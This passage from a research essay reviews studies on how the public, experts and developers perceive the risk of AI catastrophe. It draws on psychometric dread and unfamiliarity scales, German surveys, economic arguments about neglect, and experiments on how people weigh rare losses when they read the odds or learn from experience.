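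He did not think that every frightening scenario justifies action. A precaution can itself cause a catastrophe. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. If any probability above zero were enough to justify action, the list of disasters to prevent would be endless, so someone has to set priorities. He also acknowledged research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others finding that people sometimes exaggerate rare and dreaded risks.

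Wiener also expected experts to worry more than the public about uncommons risks, although the public usually worries more than experts about dangers that people have experienced. It is less clear that his expectation holds for AI, because Quinnipiac's poll found a high level of public concern.

### The people building AI

Critch was more interested in the judgment of developers than of the public. He had drafted his list of biases in 2018 for a paper on AI and human survival, but left it out because a prospective co-author thought AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science. Other psychologists had repeated the experiments behind many well-known findings about bias and failed to get the same results, so Critch chose findings that had been replicated.

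He was worried about two mistakes. Developers might not realise that a system was powerful enough to escape human control, or they might realise it and wrongly believe that the system's goals were compatible with human survival. Without an established science for checking either point, they would have to rely on intuition, which several biases could distort:

- The illusion of control is an exaggerated expectation of personal success. A review of the research covered 53 experiments.
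- Escalation of commitment is the tendency to persist with a failing plan. Software teams seem especially prone to it, and a team whose powerful system proved hard to make safe might continue with the same design.
- The mere-exposure effect makes people like things more as they become familiar. Developers who have worked with a system for months might come to trust it for that reason.
- Optimism bias, which Yampolskiy also cited, might lead developers to consider their own system safer than a competitor's, or to accept that it could harm some people but not themselves.

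Critch also included scope insensitivity, the tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the number of victims. He admitted that it could make people overestimate or underestimate the risk, but he thought underestimating it was more dangerous. Exaggerated fear did not seem to be holding AI back, since researchers were well funded and mostly optimistic about their work.

This is better evidence than an argument from films, because it concerns the people whose decisions matter most and relies on effects that psychologists have studied many times. But the experiments did not test AI developers deciding whether to release a system. For the illusion of control and mere exposure, Critch cited reviews from 1996 and 1989 that pooled published experiments. Pooling is a weaker check than repeating the experiments with thousands of new people, as Klein and colleagues did with the kiss experiment.

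Davies and Roy-Stang warn that a team preparing to launch a product may set its safety goals around the harms that come to mind first and never look for others. They recommend that companies require teams to write down many possible risks before choosing which to work on. They predict that such biases affect how people judge AI risk, but say this still needs testing. For instance, they propose asking people to rate how positive or negative their first and latest encounters with the idea of advanced AI were, then checking whether the ratings predict what those people now expect from it.

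### Neglect without bias

In a May 2026 lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction*, Andrew Leigh argued that people and governments can respond sensibly to their own incentives and still do too little about the risk. A company that builds a more capable AI system keeps much of the profit, while the benefit of making AI safer goes largely to everyone else, including its rivals. Each country gains when another pays for safety, so each has a reason to wait. The people with the most to lose are mostly not yet born, so they cannot vote, buy insurance or sue.

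Politicians also have little incentive to prevent disasters, because a government can take credit for handling a crisis well but has nothing to show for preventing one. An individual voter gains almost nothing by studying extinction risk, because one vote will hardly change what the world does about it. In 2022, Phillips-Robins could find no public cost-benefit assessment that tried to estimate the value of regulating misaligned AI, and he offered similar explanations.

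Leigh was not the first to complain that economists neglect extinction. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* noted that economists had failed to predict or prevent the financial crisis of 2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and asked whether they might also be missing solar flares, supervolcanoes, further pandemics or AI.

Greater awareness might not correct the neglect. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model in which the risk of extinction makes people more impatient. If everyone may die soon, people have more reason to enjoy things now and less reason to invest in the future, even in preventing the extinction. The result is theoretical, and nobody has shown that people who fear AI behave this way.

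Leigh cited work by the economist Charles Jones on how much might be worth spending. Even counting only people now alive, some versions of Jones's model imply that countries should spend 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI, and the main version implies more than 8%. The method starts from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If someone would pay $7,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, economists value a statistical life at $7 million, the figure Wiener reported for American health regulations in 2005.

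The answer then depends heavily on the probability. Leigh cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the coming century at about 10%. At that value of life, removing even a 1% risk would be worth $70,000 to each American, while removing a one-in-a-million risk would be worth $7. If money could reduce the risk, a government that spent almost nothing on prevention would be making an enormous mistake at 1% and a small one at one in a million.

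## Where AI falls on the scales of dread and unfamiliarity

Those who think AI catastrophe is feared too much assume that it frightens people much as nuclear power does, while those who think it is neglected assume that it seems as remote as a flood does after fifty years without one. The dimensions of dread risk and unknown risk come from the psychometric paradigm, a method psychologists have used for almost half a century to compare people's reactions to hazards.

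### How the method works

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues introduced the method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. In *What makes risk acceptable* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with as few changes as possible. They recruited 83 Americans online in 2013 and excluded eight who had clearly not read the instructions, leaving 75.

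Some participants ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying from them. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 20 meant twice as risky. The rest did the same for benefits. Everyone then rated all 30 items from 1 to 7 on nine scales, and the researchers averaged the answers for each item on each scale.

Many of the nine scales rise and fall together. If the people exposed to a hazard know little about its risks, scientists tend to know less about them too (a correlation of 0.85). Hazards that people dread also tend to be deadly (0.75). Factor analysis uses these correlations to replace the nine scales with a few dimensions that lose as little information as possible. With two dimensions, and with each scale adjusted to have the same average and spread, it approximates a hazard's rating on a scale as

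rating ≈ *a* × dread risk + *b* × unknown risk

Each scale has its own *a* and *b*, called loadings, which are the same for every hazard. A loading near 1 or −1 means that the scale follows the dimension closely, and a loading near 0 means that the two are unrelated. In 2013 the two dimensions captured 84% of the variation in the ratings. These were the loadings, with the average ratings of nuclear power and motor vehicles:

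| Scale | Meaning of a 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Loading on dread risk | Loading on unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Immediacy | Death comes later | 4.39 | 2.23 | −0.18 | 0.83 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | Not known | 3.59 | 2.14 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Knowledge among scientists | Not known | 2.47 | 2.15 | −0.10 | 0.85 |
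| Control | Controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 | −0.88 | −0.34 |
| Newness | Old | 3.73 | 5.70 | −0.31 | −0.88 |
| Chronic or catastrophic | Kills many at once | 5.97 | 4.10 | 0.85 | −0.18 |
| Common or dreaded | Gut dread | 5.28 | 2.56 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Severity | Certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 | 0.67 | −0.70 |

Participants thought nuclear power was more likely than cars to kill many people at once and that its victims could do less to protect themselves. The two differed most in the gut dread they caused. Participants rated the perceived risk of nuclear power at 64 and of motor vehicles at 50, although cars kill or injure far more people every year. People who say the public fears the wrong things have results like this in mind.

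The ranking of the 30 items by perceived risk had hardly changed since 1978 (a correlation of 0.83), but dread had become more important. The dread dimension accounted for 37% of the variation in the ratings, up from 21%, while the unknown dimension fell from 59% to 47%. Lack of control and involuntary exposure had been part of the unknown dimension in 1978 but were now part of dread. In this respect the new results are closer to Slovic's later work, including *Perception of Risk* (1987), which placed lack of control under dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that round-the-clock news may have strengthened dread, but they warn that both samples were too small for a proper statistical comparison.

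Researchers have also repeatedly found a third dimension, the number of people exposed, according to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently*. Human extinction would have the highest possible score on that dimension.

### What newness adds

People who think fear of AI is inflated usually cite its newness as well as dread, but the evidence about newness is much less consistent than the evidence about dread. When Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight scales constant, each point towards "new" added 14.4 to a hazard's perceived risk. Yet people perceived hazards that scored higher on the unknown dimension as a whole as less risky.

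This is probably because most of the unknown hazards on the list were mild. Food colouring was among the newest items, and participants thought its risks were the least known to the people exposed to them. Its perceived risk was 17, level with contraceptives and food preservatives at the bottom of the list. Smoking, which is old and well understood, was rated 56.

The figure of 14.4 is also somewhat doubtful. It comes from fitting nine overlapping scales to only 30 hazards, and the same calculation gives the implausible result that people find a hazard riskier when they can control it. In 1978 newness had almost no correlation with perceived risk (0.05). AI catastrophe would be both poorly understood and deadly, and little on the list resembles it except nuclear power as people saw it in 1978, which was far from the other items on both dimensions.

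### A thousand hazards

Thirty items are too few to settle what the dimensions are, and the researchers chose them. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) assembled a much larger collection, the Basel Risk Norms. They started with more than 10,000 nouns and verbs and used human judges and software to pick out 1,004 that could plausibly name a risk. About 1,500 people rated how risky these were, from −100 to 100, and another 2,360 rated them on the nine scales.

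A hazard's scores on the nine scales predict quite accurately how risky people will say it is. The scales explained 81.8% of the variation in perceived risk when the researchers repeatedly fitted their model to nine-tenths of the hazards and checked it on the remaining tenth.

The two classic dimensions held up less well. The first, made up largely of dread and deadliness, explained far more of the ratings than any other and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and lack of knowledge were expected to define the second dimension, but they were at least as closely related to the first. With 1,004 hazards, dread and unfamiliarity no longer look like two separate properties that each add to fear.

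Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 hazards, but Hussain and colleagues did not report its ratings. Their paper concerns how well different methods predict perceived risk across the whole list, so the published results do not show whether people placed AI nearer to nuclear energy, pandemics or climate change. Even if the ratings were available, they would describe reactions to the words "artificial intelligence", which can mean anything from a chess program to a machine that kills everyone. The researchers finished collecting data on 10 October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

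Pandemics show why it is risky to guess AI's position on these scales from its general character. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analysed Americans' ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. In all four cases, catastrophic impact, gut dread and deadliness grouped together on one dimension, and public and scientific ignorance on another. But in two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third dimension. Both are among the properties people most often cite when they call AI a dreaded risk.

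*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* disputes the widely accepted view that the public turns against any technology that is new, dreaded and run by people it distrusts. It argues that nearly all the studies supporting this view use the same misleading method, so repeating them proves little, and that the psychometric model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained.

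Much of the apparent conflict with the 81.8% figure may come from averaging. The Basel figure concerns the average rating of each hazard, and averages hide disagreement. If half the public gives nuclear power a 90 and the other half gives it a 10, the average of 50 may fit the model perfectly even though nobody gave that rating. Fox-Glassman and Weber measured how much their participants agreed about which hazards were riskier and got 0.37, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. So the scales are good at predicting which hazards a population will call risky, but may be much worse at predicting what a given person fears.

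### How people rate AI

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) at RWTH Aachen University wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "improves our health", "is misused by criminals" and "destroys humanity". Each of 1,100 Germans judged a random 15 of these developments on how likely they were, how risky they were for the participant personally, how useful they were, and whether they were good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral.

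Participants thought most of the developments were risky, with an average risk rating of 34.7, and rated them slightly negative for usefulness and clearly negative overall. Across the 71 statements, perceived risk and benefit together explained about 96% of the variation in the overall rating. How likely participants thought a development was had no relation to its overall rating (a correlation of 0.05) and no significant relation to its perceived risk (0.15).

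This result fits the idea of probability neglect on a national scale, but part of it comes from the wording of the questions. The question about the overall verdict asked people to assume that the development would come true, so they were right to ignore how likely it was. The question about risk had no such instruction. Some people may have taken it to be asking how bad the development would be for them if it happened, and others how much danger they were in.

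Unlike the Basel norms, the German survey separates catastrophe from everyday AI. It includes both human extinction and loss of control:

| In ten years, AI … | Expected likelihood | Perceived risk | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | −66.1 |
| supervises our private life | 55.6 | 67.1 | −50.6 |
| administers justice in legal matters | −28.7 | 64.6 | −43.3 |
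| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | 57.2 | −45.8 |
| independently writes news | 55.5 | 50.3 | −23.2 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −43.4 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47.0 | 20.9 | 16.0 |

The destruction of humanity by AI came 28th out of 71 for perceived risk, behind AI that writes the news and AI that reduces our need for other people. If dread inflated fear of AI catastrophe, it should have been at or near the top. People thought it fairly unlikely, but that doesn't seem to explain the low score, because they thought AI judges even less likely and gave them one of the highest scores for risk.

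The overall verdicts imply that Germans would rather lose humanity than have criminals misuse AI, which is hard to believe. Participants also rated AI art that sells for money as less useful than AI that destroys humanity (−37.6 against −29.4). Some may have treated extinction as science fiction and answered without much thought. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick reactions more than careful judgments. But the theory of dread is about quick reactions, and here they were milder for extinction than for surveillance.

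The result for loss of control better supports the claim that people exaggerate the danger. People thought it more likely than not and rated it well above average for risk. However, losing control of software can be merely annoying, and the statement did not specify that the loss would be permanent or that anyone would be harmed.

People also seem less moved by extinction than by other concerns about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least power to mobilise them, in every demographic group. Jobs and children had the most. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about their own death and see nothing in stories of extinction that relates to their own lives. The result may not mean that people fear extinction less, because the test measured how well a message might mobilise them, and someone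 can be too frightened, or feel too helpless, to join a campaign.

Brauner's group did not use the nine scales, so these results do not place AI catastrophe on the map of dread and unfamiliarity. They do suggest that either people feel little dread when they read that AI will destroy humanity, or their dread does not raise their ratings as expected.

### Experts and the public

The same group put the 71 statements to 119 academics who work on AI, mostly in Germany. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experts expected more of the developments to happen than the public did but saw less risk in them, with an average risk score of 19.3 against the public's 34.7. Perceived risk also had less influence on the experts' overall judgments than on the public's.

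A gap like this is the usual evidence that the public overrates a technology. Sunstein used the same reasoning about nuclear power. For AI catastrophe, the gap looks like this:

| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, public | Risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | 42.3 | 30.7 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | −24.2 | 57.2 | 43.9 |

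The experts thought both outcomes much less likely than the public did, which is probably the best evidence in these studies that the public overestimates the danger. The two groups differed far less in perceived risk. The difference of 11.6 points is less than a third of a step on the six-point scale that people actually used. Each expert saw only 15 statements, so about 25 experts rated each one, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

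The experts did, however, give higher risk scores than the public to AI that knows everything about a person (74.4 against 60.8), divides society (58.3 against 46.7) or can recreate itself (60.0 against 51.8). The public saw more risk in other cases, and one of the largest differences was over self-driving cars, which the public considered risky and the experts considered slightly safe. This pattern is what one would expect if the experts were answering from knowledge of particular systems, and it counts against the idea that they are simply calmer about everything.

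The experts may be wrong about catastrophe. The researchers found them through their own contacts and lists of recent authors, and 62 of the 119 described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well informed rather than as experts. People who build a technology may also underrate its dangers, for the reasons Yampolskiy gave. Brauner and colleagues caution against reading much into anyone's predictions, because experts tend to forecast only slightly better than laypeople. There is also no accident record to check either group's predictions about extinction against.

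### Whether a dreaded risk is an overestimated one

A hazard's position on the scales of dread and unfamiliarity predicts how risky people say it is. Judging whether people overestimate the risk also requires knowing how risky the hazard actually is, which the scales don't measure. So even if AI catastrophe did turn out to sit beside nuclear power on the map, that would not show that people overestimate it.

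To show that dread distorts judgment, one would need something like

perceived risk = *a* + *b* × dread + *c* × actual risk

and a value of *b* above zero. In other words, of two hazards that are equally dangerous, people would have to rate the more dreaded one as riskier. If actual risk is left out, *b* will absorb some of its effect, because the dread dimension includes how deadly a hazard is and how many people it can kill at once. Hazards that kill a lot of people tend to score high on those scales because they kill a lot of people.

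Of the 30 items, nuclear power fits the theory, since people thought it riskier than cars, but commercial aviation does not. Aviation had the second-highest score on the dread dimension, and participants rated it above nuclear power for its potential to kill many people at once (6.00 against 5.97). Yet they gave it a perceived risk of 34, compared with 50 for motor vehicles. People who dread a plane crash can evidently still know that driving is more dangerous, so a hazard's position on the map is a poor guide to whether people have misjudged it.

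Unlike these surveys, experiments can hold the actual risk constant. Sandman's comparison of nuclear waste with radon did so, and the waste alarmed people far more. That is better evidence for the distorting effect than any correlation between dread and perceived risk, although it concerns outrage at a company more than the scale of a disaster.

The word "risky" is also ambiguous. The Basel participants answered the question "How risky or safe is the following?", which has no correct answer. Some people might reasonably give a higher score to a hazard that kills ten thousand people in one day every century than to one that kills a hundred people every year, even though the average toll is the same. The single disaster could destroy a town along with everyone who might have rebuilt it. For the 30 items, participants were told more clearly to consider the risk of dying, but someone thinking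 about the worst possible reactor accident would still answer differently from someone thinking about last year's deaths.

The difficulty is even greater with AI catastrophe, because much of its dread score follows from the definition. Anyone who understands what extinction means should rate it 7 on the scale from chronic to catastrophic, 7 for severity, and close to 1 for control. Hardly anyone would take on the risk voluntarily. A low dread score would suggest that the respondent had not understood the question. None of these scales measures how likely the catastrophe is.

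Gut dread is therefore the only scale on the dread dimension that measures an emotion. That emotion might well make people overestimate or ignore the probability of AI catastrophe, but the ratings of nuclear power do not prove that it does, and the German ratings of extinction show little sign of it.

Dread also doesn't reliably predict what people want done about a risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber asked how much safer each item would have to become for its risk to be acceptable. In 1978, people had wanted larger reductions for the hazards they thought riskier (a correlation of 0.75 in one group and 0.66 in the other). By 2013 the correlations were small and no longer significant. The participants who had judged risks wanted cars to be 7.9 times safer and nuclear power only 2.5 times safer, the reverse of what dread would predict. Their answers were erratic, since they also wanted skiing to be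 12 times safer. The results are therefore better evidence against a strong link between dread and demands for safety than for any particular alternative.

### Growing familiarity

If unfamiliarity made people fear AI, the fear should be fading. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys mostly from North America and Europe, found that people were becoming more aware of AI and more familiar with it as they knowingly used AI tools on a large scale for the first time.

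The studies above can't show whether this has moved AI on the map, because none of them measured the same people, or used the same scales, before and after. The Basel norms date from the weeks before ChatGPT and could serve as a baseline if someone repeated them. For now there are only comparisons between people. In the German survey, those who felt better prepared to understand and use AI saw less risk in it, but the correlation was −0.175, which accounts for about 3% of the differences in how much risk people saw. Causation could also run the other way, with people who fear AI less being more willing to learn about it.

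Other studies have had mixed results on whether people who know more about AI are less wary of it. Brauner and colleagues cite two in which people with more technical competence trusted AI more. They also cite one by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT, and were better educated and more interested in politics, thought AI riskier. People become familiar with AI partly through the news, and an analysis of newspaper headlines found more negative coverage after ChatGPT's launch. A person may get used to a chatbot in the same year they first read that AI could cause human extinction. By 2026, polls found both heavy use of AI and widespread concern about it.

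The history of nuclear power suggests that familiarity might not lower perceived risk much. Between 1978 and 2013, nuclear power went from an extreme position on the unknown dimension to tenth out of 30. People had grown used to it, or thought that scientists had come to understand it, but they still rated it the second-riskiest item on the list, after handguns. Dread of commercial aviation, however, fell a lot over decades in which accidents and deaths declined. If the two cases are any guide, a long safety record reduces dread more than familiarity does. AI could build up such a record for ordinary uses such as driving or medical diagnosis, but years of safe chatbots would provide little evidence about a future system that people could no longer control.

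## Whether people give rare disasters too much weight or too little

In experiments with small gambles, people tend to give a rare loss too much weight when they read its odds, and too little when they learn about it from experience. Years of using chatbots safely could similarly reassure people about AI, whether or not they should be reassured. Both those who think AI catastrophe is feared too much and those who think it is neglected can cite these experiments.

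### Reading the odds

A gambler who cares only about average winnings multiplies each possible gain or loss by its probability. Prospect theory, the most influential account of how people actually choose between gambles, holds that they multiply it by a decision weight instead. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who devised the theory, proposed in 1992 that an outcome with probability p has the weight

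w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. If g is somewhat below 1, unlikely outcomes get more weight than their probability and likely outcomes get less. Tversky and Kahneman estimated g at 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of a loss then has the weight

w(0.01) = 0.01^0.69 / (0.01^0.69 + 0.99^0.69)^(1/0.69) ≈ 0.0417 / 1.051 ≈ 0.040

People would therefore treat a 1% chance of a loss roughly as if it were a 4% chance. If a loss twice as large feels twice as bad, someone with a 1% chance of losing $10,000 would pay up to about $400 for insurance, although the expected loss is $100. Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar result for a 1% chance of losing $20, where the median offer to avoid the risk was 5% of the possible loss.

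The same formula gives these weights for other probabilities:

| Probability of the loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0072% | 72 |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 8.4 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| 70% | 59% | 0.8 |

The overweighting is greatest for the least likely losses and disappears at a probability a little below 40%. It could explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets, since both make more sense to someone who overweights small chances.

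Researchers infer decision weights from people's choices, so the weights measure how much a possible outcome affects those choices, not how likely people think it is. A poll that asks how likely AI catastrophe is therefore does not measure the decision weight people give it. Even a public with accurate beliefs about the likelihood might demand more protection than those beliefs justify.

### Learning by trying

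People often have to choose without knowing the odds, as when someone decides whether to back up a hard drive and usually relies on how often one has failed before. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether people who learn from experience choose differently from people who read the odds.

They gave each of 100 students at the Technion in Haifa three of six choice problems. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons. Each press showed one outcome, drawn at random with the probabilities the first group had read. The students could press as often as they liked at no cost, and then picked one button for a final draw that counted. Each point was worth two cents.

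| Gamble | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
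| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The choice most like deciding whether to buy insurance was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most students who read the odds accepted the certain loss, while most of those who had sampled risked the larger one. Across the six choices, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. All six differences were in the direction expected if people give a rare outcome less weight after sampling than after reading about it, although one was not statistically significant. Only 25 students in each group made each choice.

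Many of the students who sampled drew too few samples, typically pressing the buttons only 15 times in total before deciding. Of the 25 who sampled the gamble with the large loss, 12 saw that loss less often than its probability implied. All 12 chose the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

Small samples usually miss rare events. If each press of a button has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, someone who presses it 20 times has about an 82% chance of seeing none (0.99^20). The other 18% of people see at least one, which makes disasters seem at least five times as common as they are. It would take 69 presses to have an even chance of seeing a disaster. If everyone pooled their results, the average would be about right, even though most people had seen no disasters.

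Recent draws also mattered more than earlier ones. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws in half and tried to predict the final choice from the average result in each half. The first half predicted 59% of choices correctly and the second half 75%. A rare event is less likely than a common one to have happened recently, so relying on recent draws would reduce its influence even on people who had sampled for a long time.

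Later experiments found a smaller difference. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018). The gap was 9.7 percentage points when they counted choices that seemed to give the rare event too much or too little weight, and 13.4 points when they counted choices that prospect theory predicted correctly.

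The gap depended most on the type of choice. It was about 20 points when one option was certain, but only about 7.5 when both were uncertain. When one option was certain, the gap was also larger for rarer events. It shrank as people worked through more problems, but paying them according to their choices had no clear effect.

In 36% of cases, people in these studies stopped sampling before they had seen every possible outcome. They then chose the option with the better average in their sample 89% of the time, compared with 66% when they had seen every outcome. An incomplete sample apparently makes a decision look easier than it is.

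### Too few disasters, or too little weight?

These results have two possible explanations. Experience might lead people to care less about a rare event even when they know how common it is, or they might have seen it too rarely to judge how common it is. In the second case, better information would correct the mistake.

The psychologists Craig Fox and Liat Hadar defended the second explanation by reanalysing the data from Haifa. When they replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies that students had seen, the usual weighting function explained the choices fairly well, since a student who never saw the large loss had no reason to give it any weight.

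Wulff and colleagues agreed that small samples were the largest cause but doubted that they were the only one. When they looked only at cases in which the frequency someone had seen was within a tenth of the true probability, a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough such cases. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* (2024) suggests that the rest of the gap may come from how people remember, represent and evaluate what they have seen. But Haines, Kvam and Turner (2023) noted that researchers still lacked a formal account of why people would weight the same probability differently after experiencing it.

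At the University of Nottingham, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tried to separate the possible causes. They showed 198 people virtual decks of cards in two colours, each colour standing for a sum of money. One group read what percentage of the cards were of each colour, and four other groups turned over cards to find out:

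- One group saw all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on the screen while choosing.
- Another group saw the whole deck but had no record, so they had to rely on memory.
- A third group had the record but did not know that they had seen the whole deck.
- The last group saw only 18 cards, too few to match the true proportions, so the rare colour turned up either too often or not often enough.

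Choices that seemed to give too much weight to the rare event were 9.35 percentage points more common among people who read the percentages than among those who turned over cards, almost exactly the average gap in the earlier studies. When the researchers tested each cause separately, only seeing the rare colour less often than it occurred in the deck had a significant effect.

Cubitt and colleagues used people's choices to estimate their decision weights. For a 2.5% chance of winning £16, the median weight was 9.6% among people who had read the percentages and 4.1% among those who had seen the whole deck and had a record of it. It was 1.2% among people who had seen too few of the rare cards, although that was not significantly different from 2.5%. So people generally overweighted rare events even after experiencing them, but an unrepresentative sample could hide this.

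Other attempts to estimate weights after sampling have disagreed. Of the 32 analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 14 found that people overweighted rare events and 12 found that they underweighted them. The other six fell in between or were inconclusive. The methods varied widely, and two teams could reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

The Nottingham result leaves open whether people react the same way to a sample and to a stated probability when the numbers match. Four harmless draws and one disaster suggest a probability of 20% but do not establish it. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, therefore compared three groups: one saw a sample one draw at a time, one read a written record of the same sample, and one read the same proportions as definite probabilities. People gave rare events the most weight after reading definite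 probabilities, less after reading a record, and the least after seeing the draws themselves.

Some of the gap may therefore be a reasonable response to uncertainty. Klingebiel and Zhu found that people who had only a sample took account of how strongly it favoured one option, and chose the better option more often than people who knew the odds. Reading the odds doesn't always lead to clearer thinking than relying on experience.

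A run of harmless draws doesn't prove that the danger is zero, though. Klingebiel and Zhu's calculations assume that, at the start, every possible probability of disaster is equally likely. Someone who starts with that assumption and sees 20 harmless draws should still give the next draw a 1 in 22 chance of disaster, or about 4.5%. The exact figure depends heavily on the starting assumption, but no finite number of harmless draws would bring it down to zero.

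### A danger known only from description

Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so people can know about it only from what others tell them. The experiments with stated odds suggest they will give it too much weight, by an amount that depends on how likely they think it is. Someone who accepts Toby Ord's estimate of about 10% would act as if the chance were 17%, a fairly modest exaggeration.

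For people who are already pessimistic, the formula predicts underweighting instead. The median listener gave a probability of 50% before the Harvard talk and 70% after it, which the formula converts to weights of 45% and 59%. If prospect theory applies to such people at all, they would do slightly too little about the danger, given what they believe. The charge of overweighting applies mainly to people who think the chance is small and still want a great deal done about it.

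However, warnings about AI rarely come with the exact odds that people had in these experiments. Hertwig and Wulff, in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, distinguish people who have a description of a risk, experience of it, both, or neither. They say that research on the gap cannot predict how people will respond to a danger that nobody has experienced and whose odds nobody can describe. They suggest that researchers in Wuhan may have been in this position when the first reports of COVID-19 appeared. AI catastrophe is close to this case, because any probability given in a warning is somebody's judgment rather than a recorded frequency.

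A warning that gives no odds can still make a danger seem more likely. According to Hertwig and Wulff, people tend to judge a risk as more probable when someone breaks it down into its parts. A warning that second-hand smoke causes asthma attacks, lung cancer and heart disease should alarm people more than a warning that it is bad for their health. Similarly, a list of ways AI could kill people might be more alarming than a general statement that AI is dangerous, even though the list contains no new evidence about the total risk.

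People do have experience of AI itself, and nearly all of it is harmless compared with a catastrophe. Someone may have asked a chatbot thousands of questions and received nothing worse than some bad answers. If they treat each conversation like a button press in the sampling experiments, those experiments suggest that they will come to give catastrophe too little weight.

Even extensive experience may provide very little evidence about a rare harm. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of a doctor who vaccinates children against measles, mumps and rubella. If the vaccine causes a seizure in 2 out of every 10,000 children, the doctor would have to give 23,024 vaccinations to have a 99% chance of seeing one. A doctor who has given a thousand without seeing a seizure has learned little about the risk. A chatbot user has learned even less about the risk of catastrophe, because the AI system that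 people fear may not exist yet.

In the gambling experiments, the few people who see the rare disaster overestimate the danger, which balances the underestimates of the many who never see it. Extinction allows no second attempt, as Wiener noted, and it would also leave no survivors to provide that balance.

Looking for longer would not solve the problem. Wulff and colleagues cite two studies in which frightened people sampled more than happy people. The frightened people typically drew 45 times, compared with 28 for happy people in one study and 6 in the other. Fear could therefore help people discover that a button sometimes produces a loss. But a frightened person who spends longer examining today's chatbots will mostly find more harmless conversations.

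### A warning and a safe record

Many people have both heard warnings about AI and used it safely. Hertwig and Wulff conclude that when a description conflicts with experience, people often give more weight to experience and sometimes ignore the description altogether. They cite a study of 14 well-known oddities in how people choose between described gambles. Most of these disappeared or reversed after people had made a few choices and seen the results, even though they still had the full description.

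Nearly 800,000 people live in the area most at risk from Mount Vesuvius, despite dire warnings from volcanologists and offers of cash to move. The volcano last erupted in 1944, so most of them have never seen it erupt. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that decades of safety have led residents to take the warnings less seriously. But, like uninsured Californians, residents may find protection too expensive, since the cash may not make up for leaving their jobs, homes and relatives.

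A study of floods offers better evidence that a lack of recent experience matters, because it followed the same places over time. According to Hertwig and Wulff, researchers examined nearly 1,300 settlements that had suffered major floods. People moved to safer ground afterward, but the second generation began to settle closer to the river again. This fits Yudkowsky's account of why people neglect floods. That account may be harder to apply to AI, since these communities had learned from a disaster for a generation before they forgot it.

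In experiments by Greg Barron and colleagues, which Hertwig and Wulff also describe, people gave a warning more weight when they received it at the start than after they had made several safe choices. An early warning can lead people to begin cautiously and stay cautious out of habit. If the same is true of AI, people who heard about the danger before they began using chatbots should take it more seriously than people who first heard about it after years of harmless use. A survey comparing the two groups could test this, though people who heard the warnings early may differ in other ways.

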